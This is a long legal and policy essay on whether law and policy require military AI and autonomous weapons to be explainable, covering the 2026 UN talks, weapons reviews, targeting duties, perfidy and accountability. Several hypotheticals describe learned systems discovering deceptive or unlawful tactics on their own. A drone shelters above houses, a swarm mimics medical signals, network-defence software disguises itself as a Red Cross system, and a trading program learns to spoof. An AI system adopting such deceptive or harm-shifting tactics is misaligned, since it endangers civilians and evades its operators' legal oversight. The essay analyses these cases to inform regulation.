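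Opponents of the clause raised three problems, the first being that its terms were unclear. Russia said that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" with some rewording, but had reservations about "traceable" and "explainable" because states share no common interpretation of them and don't know what they would require of a weapon's designers. The United Arab Emirates also pointed to the lack of agreed definitions.

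This complaint was fair, but a representative of the University of Nottingham proposed definitions the next day, according to the Korean magazine 한겨레21's *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Traceability would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. This definition of explainability is rather weak, because the crew that watched the drone's forty test flights could have met it without knowing about the houses.

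Some states thought the clause required too much of the technology. Türkiye called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and France said that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary. Both wanted the word "adequately" restored, as did Australia and Singapore. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. These states' positions were quite close, and restoring "adequately" might have satisfied them.

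The legal objection was harder to answer. The United States argued that states should tie any duty to understand a weapon to existing rules such as distinction and proportionality. Israel objected to the related ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. It said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, but does not require foreseeing a weapon's effects before using it, since surprises are common in battle.

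Ireland answered that existing law is "a floor, not a ceiling". The convention's protocol on mines already contains technical design requirements that go beyond the general law of armed conflict, so a text on autonomous weapons could do the same. This is a good precedent, but it doesn't help much in a group where a single objection can block agreement.

### What the states adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 한겨레21, none of the four terms appears in it. States also deleted the ban on weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. They deleted the clause against weapons significantly changing their own mission parameters too, which was the rule that came nearest to preventing Roff's strategic robot.

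The report kept part of the idea. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week, the chair told states that the report still includes a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is close to what the United States had been willing to accept. A state could meet this requirement by testing a weapon thoroughly, without finding out why it behaves as it does.

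The wording on human control changed as well. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025. The adopted report uses "control and human judgement" instead. Portugal and Pakistan had resisted this word order because "human" no longer applies to "control", so a machine might be allowed to provide the control.

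Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was more hopeful, judging that the report omitted much of the group's progress but was still good enough to start treaty negotiations.

Russia welcomed the outcome. It holds that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China also welcomed the report, in a short statement that did not mention explanation. Its most specific proposal, in a 2022 working paper, was to class autonomous weapons as unacceptable if, among other things, they kill indiscriminately, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. These criteria concern whether people can predict and stop a weapon, so they would not necessarily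 rule out an opaque one.

### Two more years of talks

At their November 2026 meeting, the convention's member states gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, Jurist reported, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding until the drafting is finished. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms.

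The mandate became weaker during the last night. Løvold describes a version from about two in the morning under which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by half past three.

Under the new mandate, anyone can propose an explainability clause again, but supporters will now have to persuade India, Russia and the United States to add terms that those states resisted when the draft already included them. In September, Ireland had wanted the four terms in the report so that later negotiators could carry them forward.

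### The system, its effects or each decision

The texts differ most in what people are supposed to understand.

| Text | What people should understand | Legal or practical force |
|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | The system: its technology, development and methods of operation | Policy for Pentagon staff |
| NATO principles, 2021 | The system, "appropriately" | Political commitment by allies |
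| Red Cross position, 2021 | The weapon's effects | Recommendation to states |
| UK principles, 2022 | The system and its outputs | Policy, with a directive for ministry staff |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The system's controls | Order to Pentagon staff |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | The system: its capabilities, limitations and documentation | Voluntary, about 60 states |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | The system's outputs | Voluntary, about 60 states |
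| UN draft, August 2026 | The weapon's functioning and effects | None, as states removed the clause |
| UN report, September 2026 | The weapon's use and anticipated effects | Non-binding, adopted by consensus |

None of these texts clearly requires anyone to obtain the machine's reason for each attack. The British principles and the Blueprint come closest because they cover outputs, but an officer can understand an output such as "Attack the bridge at dawn" without knowing what produced it.

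Staff would catch different mistakes by understanding the system than by understanding its effects. Staff who had to anticipate the drone's effects would notice that it flew low over a village, and could forbid the route without learning why the drone chose it. If they had to understand how engineers had developed the drone, they might discover the faulty simulator and realize that the drone would likely seek out houses in valleys where nobody had tested it. An army that wants to catch both kinds of mistakes would need to combine the American principles with something like the Red Cross position.

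The UN texts leave out decision-support software, so the only rules in the table that apply to it are general ones on military AI, such as the American, British and NATO principles, which governments can change on their own. This gap matters because, for now, strategies that officers can't understand are more likely to come from planning software than from a drone.

### Has policy retreated from explainability?

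Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (August 2024) that commanders need to understand the basis of a machine's recommendation to apply the law of armed conflict. He also argued that most recent policy had nevertheless moved away from explainability as a founding principle, citing NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 and the Political Declaration.

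Neither example is very strong. By Sullivan's own account, NATO recommitted to its 2021 principles, which include explainability, but set no goals for achieving it. That may show a lack of interest, but NATO did not withdraw the principle.

The Political Declaration's wording on auditable methods closely follows the American principles of 2020, which didn't use the word "explainable" either, so it is hard to call the Declaration a retreat from them. Sullivan also objects that the Declaration deals with the parts that go into a model and not with the model itself, but overlooks its measure on understanding a system's capabilities and limitations. Still, a commander wouldn't learn from either measure why the software had picked a target.

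Less than two weeks after Sullivan's article appeared, the REAIM summit produced the Blueprint, which explicitly commits to explainability, so the claim was premature as a description of policy in 2024.

It fits the UN talks of 2026 much better. Explainability was in the June draft but had been dropped by the September report, and the states that opposed it include some of the world's largest military powers. Still, most of the states whose statements on the clause are quoted here wanted to keep it in some form, and under a consensus rule a few opponents can remove what a majority supports.

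Sullivan suspected two causes: the success of systems like ChatGPT, which encouraged developers to build first and explain later, and a belief that the best-performing models are the hardest to explain. Turkey and France have similar reservations about what learning systems can achieve, and better explanation tools might remove them. Clear definitions might satisfy Russia and India. The United States objects that the law contains no separate duty to understand a weapon, and that objection would remain even if every weapon's decisions could be explained perfectly.

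## Must a commander understand the tactics for an attack to be lawful?

At the UN talks, the United States argued that the law of armed conflict contains no separate duty to understand a weapon. Even lawyers who worry about opaque weapons largely agree. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) find no rule that bans opaque AI, and they don't expect states to adopt one soon. But they argue that the existing rules depend on foresight. Proportionality, for instance, depends on the harm and the advantage that an attacker expects, and commanders who can't tell how a weapon will behave have no basis for either expectation. They therefore conclude that a state arguably cannot lawfully use a fully opaque weapon.

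That conclusion applies only to "fully opaque" weapons, by which Kwik and Van Engers mean weapons that people cannot interpret to any degree. They cite the view that it would probably be enough to know how a weapon's inputs affect its behaviour. The crew that watched forty test flights of the drone already knew something about that. They also concede that nobody can expect a commander to analyse an algorithm in the field, when lives are at stake. The commander needs only a "reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. Kwik and Van Engers would rather make software interpretable during development, so that engineers can find its weaknesses and warn its users.

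Whether a commander needs to know more than this depends on the duty. Some duties concern only what an attack does, but others concern its purpose or how it works.

### Law and ethics

Many people feel that nobody should be killed for a reason that no human can state. This is a moral view, and it could be right even if the law required no explanation. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) argue that governments should keep legal and ethical demands apart. They complain that the British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones.

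Their main example comes from a set of "AI Ethics Playing Cards" that a ministry laboratory helped develop. On one card, a commander launches an urgent strike on the advice of planning software. The software relied on flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The card's commentary calls this a "tragic outcome" and says developers should ensure software supports human judgement and doesn't replace it.

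Sari and Evans reply that this distinction has little legal importance. If the commander asked the software whether any civilians were present and accepted its answer, it is hard to say whether the software supported the commander's judgement or replaced it, and the commander has the same duties either way. A commander who had no good grounds for trusting the software, no clear idea of its rationale and no interest in other available information broke the law, regardless of the outcome.

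The same separation can also favour a machine, because a weapon that doesn't explain itself can still be used lawfully, even though people may have good moral reasons to want an explanation.

### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined, but no state may use an indiscriminate weapon, meaning one that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot control. A UN tribunal judged the M-87 Orkan rocket indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb.

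Reviewers can measure how widely a rocket scatters. Learned software is harder to review because it may behave differently in untested conditions, and nobody can list every way it might fail at a complex task. According to Kwik and Van Engers, reviewers must consider the means a system selects as well as its goal, so they could properly examine the drone's tendency to fly over houses. Kwik and Van Engers add that the law has never required perfect accuracy, and urge states to consider what level of reliability would be acceptable.

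The answer also depends on where an army plans to use the weapon. Kwik's presentation *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026) gives a counterexample to the claim that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. An army might use the system in a desert, and if only enemy soldiers are there, it endangers no civilians.

Reviewers can therefore approve a weapon on conditions, such as "never fly over a village". A commander can follow this rule without knowing why it exists, but the reviewers have to know enough to write it. If all forty test flights took place over empty ground, the results would give them no reason to write a rule about villages, but an account of what the drone had learned in its simulator would. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, similarly argues that explanations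 could show testers which cues a weapon uses to recognise targets and where its abilities end, although they would not make it any better at telling civilians from combatants.

So the duty to review a weapon concerns its effects, but reviewers may need reasons to predict effects that the tests didn't cover.

Article 36 also leaves gaps. Sari and Evans point out that it doesn't stop a state from developing or owning a weapon the state could never lawfully use, or apply to a company designing a weapon independently of any government. Planning software may also escape review because, in their view, software that only advises a commander is neither a means nor a method of attack. It might become a method, though, if other weapons struck the targets it chose without anyone making a further decision.

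The commander still has decisions to make after even a thorough review. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 commits the country to Article 36 reviews, but according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the military is still working out how to turn the policy into an operational standard.

### Trading accuracy for explanation

A state may have to choose between an accurate weapon that is hard to explain and a less accurate one that is easier to explain. Kwik and Van Engers considered this choice in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023). They argue that the law sets a minimum for both qualities, and that a state should give priority to performance once a weapon meets both minimums. If P stands for performance and X for explainability, the guideline is:

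choose the highest P, as long as P ≥ P(min) and X ≥ X(min)

Suppose an army is comparing three target-recognition models and has a way to score explainability out of 10. Model A is right 98% of the time and scores 2, model B is right 95% of the time and scores 5, and model C is right 91% of the time and scores 9. If the minimums are 90% for accuracy and 4 for explainability, the army should choose B. Model A is too opaque, and C would make nearly twice as many mistakes as B to provide explanations that the law doesn't require.

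This order of priorities seems sensible, because a mistaken identification can kill somebody. But the result depends on the minimum set for explainability. If it were 6 instead of 4, the army would have to choose C and accept four more errors in every hundred identifications. There is also no agreed unit for measuring explainability. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre in The Hague, stresses in its summary of the work that explanations help to establish who is accountable when a weapon makes an error. An explanation given after the attack could serve that purpose.

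The trade-off may also be smaller than the guideline implies. Rudin's work on predicting rearrest showed that a simple model can sometimes be as accurate as a complex one. An army that found such a model for its weapon would not have to give up accuracy to have a system its commanders could understand.

### Verifying the target

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains that attackers must make every feasible effort to verify a target, but they don't have to be right every time. If they are in doubt, they must look for more information, and they break the law if they bomb on mere suspicion.

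Sullivan argues in the Lieber Institute article that commanders can hardly verify a target if they don't know what information led the software to propose it, or how the software weighted that information. The problem is worst with civilians who take part in the fighting, because they lose their protection while they do so, but the law has no agreed definition of taking part. A commander has to judge honestly from the facts, which is difficult when only the software has processed them.

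Others think reliability is enough. Wood compares advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to predict them without being able to explain everything they do. Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the rules require a certain analysis but don't require a human to perform it. If a machine can distinguish lawful targets well enough, Jensen sees no legal reason to forbid it from doing so.

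Current practice gives some support to the view that a commander need not understand the tactics. Quéguiner notes that commanders nearly always depend on indirect information from intelligence services, and that the law doesn't require them to have first-hand knowledge of a target. But a commander can telephone an intelligence officer and ask where a report came from.

Sari and Evans take a position between these two. In their view, a commander may rely on software that can verify targets to the standard the law requires, and other people's testing and review can provide the necessary reassurance. Without that reassurance, the commander's staff must check the software's conclusions themselves, which takes time and may defeat the purpose of using it. A commander who has neither the reassurance nor the staff checks is effectively guessing, and the attack may be indiscriminate.

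It is hard to say when software meets the standard, because programmers would have to express the required certainty as a number, and nobody agrees whether a high level of certainty means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The standard also varies with the situation. A headquarters that can choose when to attack should be more certain than a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

A commander using even very reliable software still needs to consider other available information, and here the software's reasons can matter. Suppose a staff thinks a warehouse is equally likely to be an arms store or a civilian depot. The software flags it as an arms store, and in tests it flagged real arms stores nine times as often as civilian depots. An informant also reports weapons inside, and such reports have been four times as common for arms stores as for depots. If the flag and the report are independent evidence, the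 odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 that the warehouse is an arms store, a probability of about 97%.

But the software may have flagged the warehouse because it had already processed the informant's report. In that case the staff have counted the report twice, and the odds may be no better than 9 to 1, which means a 10% chance, not 3%, that they are about to bomb a civilian depot. They can't discover the double counting from the software's test results, however good those are.

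Sullivan is therefore right that commanders often need to know what information a recommendation is based on. It is less clear that they need to know how the software weighed that information, if thorough testing has shown that it usually weighs information well. Software can list its sources without explaining its neural network, and such a list would have prevented the mistake about the warehouse.

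### Weighing civilian harm

The rule of proportionality is more demanding because it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker reasonably expected, not on what happened.

Software can help with the first half of the comparison by estimating how many civilians an attack would harm. A commander can use a reliable estimate without knowing how the software produced it, as one might use a weather forecast. But Sari and Evans say that a commander who let software compare the harm with the advantage would need either to have absolute confidence in it or to "clearly understand, review and accept the exact factual and legal reasoning". This is as strict as anything in Sullivan's article, although Sari and Evans are otherwise fairly willing to let commanders rely on machines.

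Sullivan adds that a target's value changes as the war progresses, and quotes Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. Jensen thinks a machine may lawfully apply the rule if it can do so adequately, but acknowledges it is unclear what future technology will allow.

Salmanowitz describes two ways that might make a weapon comply with the rule. Operators could set in advance a limit on the civilian harm they would accept for a particular kind of target. Programmers could also prevent a weapon from attacking unless its explanation met certain criteria. This check could work as an extra safeguard because it can only stop attacks. But it tests the explanation rather than the decision, so an unfaithful explanation could pass and hide the real reason.

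The advantage of an attack may also depend on a larger plan. Quéguiner gives the example of an army trying to stop its enemy from crossing a river. The army gains little unless it destroys every bridge, so a strike on one bridge may look disproportionate by itself but still be lawful as part of the whole operation.

Now suppose planning software recommends bombing a bridge beside a crowded market. It reports only that the strike would raise the chance of winning the campaign from 61% to 64%. The staff can estimate how many people would die, but they don't know what the strike is supposed to achieve. The software's plan may depend on destroying four more bridges next week. If the commander doesn't intend to approve those attacks, there may be no reason to make this one.

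A three-point rise in the chance of victory doesn't look like the "concrete and direct" advantage that the rule requires. The forecast might deserve some weight if the software had successfully planned hundreds of similar campaigns, but no army has software with such a record. To decide lawfully, the commander needs to know what the strike is for and which later actions its benefit depends on. The software's predicted sequence of moves would probably be enough to show this. People can accept a move like AlphaGo's move 37 on trust when the only risk is losing a game, but a commander can't weigh civilian deaths against a benefit that nobody can describe.

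### Choosing a method and calling off an attack

Attackers must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm. Quéguiner shows that this duty can affect the timing, location and angle of an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the US-led coalition advised its pilots to attack bridges in cities lengthwise, so that bombs that fell short or long would be more likely to land in the river than on houses.

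Software might choose tactics like these for itself. To check them, the staff need to compare the danger to civilians with that of other feasible tactics, which mostly requires predictions. Knowing the software's reason for choosing a tactic can help them see which alternatives are feasible. If the drone is avoiding the valley because of a radar, and the staff know that the enemy moved the radar yesterday, they can send the drone up the valley.

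An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack on learning that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner describes a NATO pilot in 1999 who, after firing at a radar in Yugoslavia, noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. The pilot could do this without knowing why the planners had chosen that radar.

The question is harder when someone in the field sees new danger but doesn't know the whole plan. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver about to fire at a bridge who notices a crowd of civilians sheltering under it. The driver must at least wait for them to leave or ask headquarters to confirm the order. According to Jensen, an autonomous weapon must likewise be able to suspend an attack because of what its own sensors detect or information somebody sends it. A weapon without a radio link can't contact headquarters, so its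 operators would have to program it to hold its fire in such a case.

### Two ways to cut a telephone link

Under Article 57(3), an attacker who could gain "a similar military advantage" from several military objectives must choose the one likely to put civilians and their property in the least danger. Quéguiner notes that drafters treated a 1956 version of the rule more as a recommendation, but that it is now binding. His example is a choice between a telephone exchange and transmission lines far from any town.

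Suppose an army wants to cut the link between an enemy headquarters and its troops for 48 hours. Its planning software considers both targets and makes these invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Exchange in the town | Line outside the town |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 93% | 91% |
| Average disruption | 44.6 hours | 43.7 hours |
| Expected civilian deaths | 12 | 0.2 |

The designers rewarded the software only for success, so it recommends attacking the exchange. On average, that would gain the army less than an extra hour of disruption and kill 60 times as many civilians as attacking the line. If the two advantages count as similar, as they surely should, Article 57(3) requires the army to choose the line.

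An officer could easily miss this. A lawyer who reviewed only the attack on the exchange might find it proportionate, because cutting the link could be very valuable. The software's explanation, that the exchange offered the highest chance of success, could also be true and complete. The officer needs to see the other target and the expected deaths for both.

Designers might try to solve the problem by giving the software 100 points for success and deducting some number of points, w, for each expected civilian death. The software would then choose the line if:

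91 − 0.2w > 93 − 12w

This is true whenever w is greater than about 0.17, so a deduction of 0.2 points per death would be enough. But if the exchange had a 94% chance of success, the software would choose it again, with a score of 91.6 against 90.96. Three percentage points still seems a small gain for the deaths of 12 people.

This method is flawed because it always lets the software exchange lives for a better chance of success at a fixed rate. Article 57(3) doesn't allow that exchange when the advantages are similar. A better method would be to find all the targets that offer a similar advantage, then pick the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers sketch a hypothetical targeting system in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* that combines learning from data with explicit knowledge and takes account of the law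 from the start. Somebody would still have to decide how close two advantages must be to count as similar. The software would also have to include the line among its possible targets.

Jensen thinks a weapons review should probably check whether an autonomous weapon can apply Article 57(3). Jensen also expects autonomous systems to help commanders find the target whose attack would least endanger civilians. That is plausible, since software can compare far more targets than a staff officer can, provided it is programmed to include civilians in the comparison.

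### Constant care

The duties discussed so far apply to attacks. Article 57(1) also requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which Quéguiner takes to include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. This duty would therefore apply to the drone's flight over the village even if the drone never fired a missile.

Sullivan argues that constant care requires commanders to understand the basis of a targeting recommendation, because they need to stay aware of the situation as it changes. For the drone's route, a good map might be enough, because anyone who saw the planned flight could notice the village and ask for another route without knowing why the software had chosen this one.

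The reason for a tactic matters under a different rule, the ban on using civilians as a shield. Suppose two drones fly the same route over a village. One takes it because it is the shortest, and the other because its software has learned that gunners rarely fire at aircraft above houses. The villagers may face the same danger from both, but only the second drone takes the route for the protection their presence gives it. Whether an army can "use" civilians this way unknowingly is a question of intent. Once an engineer has discovered the reason, the army would find it hard to defend sending the drone over the village again.

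### Ruses and perfidy

The law allows a great deal of deception. In 1999 Yugoslavia set out decoys to draw NATO's fire, which Quéguiner treats as a lawful ruse. The law forbids perfidy, in which fighters lead the enemy to believe that the law protects them and then betray that belief to kill, injure or capture someone. A dummy tank is a ruse, but hiding gunmen in an ambulance for an attack is perfidy because it leads the enemy to believe that the law protects the people inside.

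Machines complicate this because they can deceive one another. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and does not attack, and the convoy then launches armed drones that kill people.

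Software has no beliefs, so a strict reading of the rule might not cover this. White and colleagues argue that it should, because the software held its fire in response to a signal of legal protection. Otherwise, an army whose machines respected medical signals would be easier to attack and would have a reason to make the machines less careful. This argument from the rule's purpose is strong, but it doesn't settle what the words "confidence" and "believe" mean.

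White and colleagues also mention that a machine might broadcast a signal that sounds like random noise to people but that the enemy's software interprets as a sign of a medical convoy.

Suppose a swarm of attack drones discovers such a noise in training, and it raises the share of drones that get past the defences from 30% to 80%. The noise might be jamming the enemy's radar, which is ordinary electronic warfare. It might make the drones look like a flock of birds, which would be a ruse. Or it might make them look like medical aircraft, in which case an army that knew this and used the noise to kill people would probably be committing perfidy. The success rate and the casualties could be the same in all three cases, so a commander who predicted both perfectly would still not know whether the tactic was lawful.

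In this case, the law makes it necessary to know why the tactic works, rather than why the swarm chose it. Even a faithful explanation from the swarm might not help, because the swarm may have learned only that the noise works. Engineers would have to find out how the noise affects the enemy, perhaps by playing it to a copy of the enemy's recognition software and checking what label the software gives it.

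A machine could also discover a forbidden deception in defence. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider software that protects a military computer network and learns by trial and error. It might find that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone, and disguise the network as one of them. Perfidy requires an intent to deceive, but the ban on misusing protective emblems doesn't, so the disguise could break the law even if no human had thought of it. (Lawyers disagree about which digital signals count as emblems.)

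Other disguises could work equally well but have a different legal status. According to Kwik and Wiese, the software could probably lawfully pose as an ordinary civilian network if it was only defending itself. Lawyers disagree about whether it could lawfully pose as an enemy network. An officer who knew only that attacks had fallen by half couldn't tell which disguise the software was using.

Kwik and Wiese suggest training such software not to imitate certain signs and addresses. This would prevent the obvious abuses without requiring anyone to understand how the software works. It wouldn't stop the swarm, whose noise doesn't resemble any sign a programmer would think to list.

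### Which duties need reasons

People can do much of what the law requires before and during an attack if they can predict the weapon's effects. They can estimate civilian casualties, choose a safer angle or call off a strike without knowing why a machine selects a particular tactic. For Article 57(3), they also need predictions about the targets the machine rejected. This supports Wood's view for a well-tested weapon with a narrow task.

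Sullivan's view is more convincing for planning software. Staff verifying a target often need to know which information the software used, and a commander judging proportionality needs to know what the attack is meant to achieve. When an attack involves deception or human shields, someone must know how the tactic works, because two tactics with the same effects can differ in legality.

None of these duties clearly requires a commander to know what happened inside a neural network. Reviewers come closest to needing that knowledge, since it may be their only way to predict what a weapon will do outside its tests, and they usually have months to look for it. Commanders mostly need reasons about the plan and the enemy, which their staff can often work out themselves in a few hours. These duties are much harder to meet if an army gives its staff five minutes for each target, no matter how good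 its software's explanations are.

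## Who answers when nobody can say why the machine acted?

Suppose the drone that shelters above villages flies again, and this time the enemy's gunners fire at it anyway. A shell misses the drone, hits a house and kills four people. Nobody told the drone to fly there, and nobody yet knows what its software learned about houses. The army now has to find out what happened, keep it from happening again and decide whether to punish anyone.

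Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that international law requires states to search for people suspected of "grave breaches", the most serious violations, and either try them or hand them over to another state. States must also suppress every other violation. According to Kwik and Van Engers, suppression includes investigating, disciplining those responsible and changing the instructions for using a weapon. If a weapon malfunctions, its users must find the cause and correct it, or withdraw the weapon if they can't. The army should also correct any other weapons that run the same software.

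An army needs to know why a drone acted as it did to repair it, but it can ground the drone or ban it from flying over villages without knowing. The lack of an explanation is therefore a poor excuse for letting the same thing happen again. It is a bigger obstacle to punishing someone, because a court usually has to establish what that person knew and intended.

The law doesn't prescribe how to investigate. Some armies assess the results of every strike automatically. Some also hold safety investigations into technical failures and administrative investigations into mistakes that may not be crimes. Bo and colleagues think administrative investigations deserve more attention, because violations involving autonomous weapons may often result from small failures by several people. The drone case fits this description because different teams built the simulator, tested the drone and sent it into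 the valley.

### The trader who asked for a decoy

Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the problem of intent with a commodities trading case, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). In 2011 Coscia, an American trader, used two programs he had commissioned to buy and sell futures, contracts for a later sale at a price fixed now. Judge Ripple explained that, to sell copper futures, a program placed a small sell order slightly above the market price, then much larger buy orders at rising prices. The apparent demand pushed the price up until somebody accepted the small order. The program then did the reverse to buy the contracts back more cheaply, and cancelled the large orders. Each round took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

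This is called spoofing, which American law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted something that would act like a "decoy" and "pump" the market. A jury convicted Coscia, and he was sentenced to three years in prison.

Kwik and Van Engers say the court relied heavily on this testimony, and they ask what would have happened without it. Suppose Coscia had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had discovered by itself that spoofing was profitable. Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* explains why this would be harder to prosecute. A program has no intent, so courts look at its instructions for signs of what its designer or user wanted. A learning program's instructions might reveal only the goal of making money, which is legal.

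When investigators asked Coscia why his program cancelled the large orders but not the small ones, he replied that this was "just how it was programmed". That was a weak answer because he had commissioned the program, but it could be true if given by a trader whose program had learned to spoof on its own.

There was other evidence against Coscia besides the testimony. LexBlog quotes the court as saying that the program's parameters "clearly indicate an intent to cancel". His trading record also looked suspicious, because on one exchange only 0.5% of his large orders were filled, compared with about 52% of his small ones. A program that had taught itself to spoof might contain no written rule about cancelling, but it would leave a similar record. A trader who read that record every evening could honestly claim in the first week not to know what the program was doing, but he could hardly do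 so by the tenth week.

### A lawful goal and an unlawful tactic

Coscia's programmer understood that the decoy was meant to provoke other trading programs. The drone swarm that learned to broadcast a noise could deceive enemy software in much the same way. Suppose the swarm kills twelve soldiers, and engineers then discover that the enemy software had mistaken the noise for a medical aircraft.

If the commander had asked for a signal that imitated medical aircraft, the case would resemble Coscia's, and the request would be strong evidence of intent. If the commander had asked only for a swarm that could get through, which is a lawful goal, the prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew about how the swarm would do it.

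How much the commander must have known depends on which law the court applies. Bo and colleagues set out the differing standards for unlawful attacks on civilians. Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to have acted "wilfully". The Red Cross interprets this to include recklessness (foreseeing a risk and taking it anyway) but not ordinary carelessness. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Its definition covers someone who is aware that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and many scholars think this excludes recklessness.

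Suppose an engineer warned the commander that the noise might imitate a protected signal, and the commander launched the swarm without having anyone check. By standards like these, a court might find the commander reckless under the Protocol but be unable to convict under the Rome Statute. Without the warning, it would be difficult to convict under either.

This gives people a reason not to ask questions. Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity could protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant, as might happen with the swarm. Testing the noise might take an afternoon, but the result could make an otherwise innocent commander guilty. An army can counter this incentive by disciplining officers who skip such tests. Criminal law helps less because, as Bo and colleagues point out, failing to take precautions in an attack violates the law of armed conflict but isn't in itself a war crime.

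### Who caused the deaths?

A prosecutor also has to show that the accused caused the harm. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a missile that a gust of wind blows into an apartment building. The wind is the most direct cause, but the person who launched the missile still caused the deaths in law, because a reasonable person would have considered the wind.

An enemy shell killed the four villagers, and the drone was there because its software had chosen the route. But anyone who looked at the planned route could have foreseen that flying low over houses, within range of enemy guns, might get people killed. A court could therefore reasonably hold, without learning anything about the simulator, that the staff helped cause the deaths.

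Unusual failures are harder to judge. Suppose an enemy paints its trucks with a pattern meant to hide them from drones, and a similar pattern on a school bus makes the weapon's software classify the bus as a rocket launcher. The enemy contributed to the mistake unintentionally, and the commander had no reason to expect it. Kwik and Van Engers think it would be easier to assign blame if people could interpret the software. A user would have caused the result if they used the weapon when they knew, or should have known, that such patterns could cause a fatal error. Explaining one accident can therefore alert users to the risk and make them responsible for later ones.

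Even a complete explanation may implicate too many people. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) discusses tort law, which governs compensation for harm, and argues that calling AI "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead lawyers. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that causation is spread across so many people. That seems right for the drone. An engineer who discovered why it favored houses would still have to ask who built the simulator, who accepted it and who decided that forty test flights were enough.

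### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes they didn't order if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing them and failed to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers would also expect commanders to keep up with the technology. On this view, a commander who ignored a software update that would have made a weapon more accurate might be negligent.

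Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, which limits its use here even though "should have known" is a much easier standard for a prosecutor to meet than intent. Bo and colleagues report one view that a commander's relationship to an autonomous weapon resembles that to a human soldier, and another that only a human subordinate can commit the underlying crime. The second view is more convincing, because software cannot form a criminal intent and no court can punish it. If the operator who launched the swarm had no criminal intent either, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. The doctrine is therefore much more useful when soldiers misuse a weapon than when everyone follows the manual and the software does something terrible.

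A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. It is responsible if it broke an international obligation through people whose conduct counts as its own, and a guilty mind matters only if the obligation itself includes one. A responsible state must stop the violation, offer assurances against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation.

States disagree about whether a malfunction counts as a violation. Bo and colleagues quote the American position that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland maintains that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunctions. On the American view, investigators who want to hold a state responsible may need to know why the software acted as it did to tell an accident from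 a violation. They would probably need to know this less often on the Swiss view.

Some violations can be proved without technical evidence about the software. If a state that has joined Additional Protocol I adopted the drone without reviewing it first, it broke its duty to review the weapon, whatever the software did over the village.

### Evidence from a weapon that no longer exists

Many weapons destroy themselves when they work properly, so an investigator may have only a crater to examine. What other evidence survives depends largely on decisions the army made before launch.

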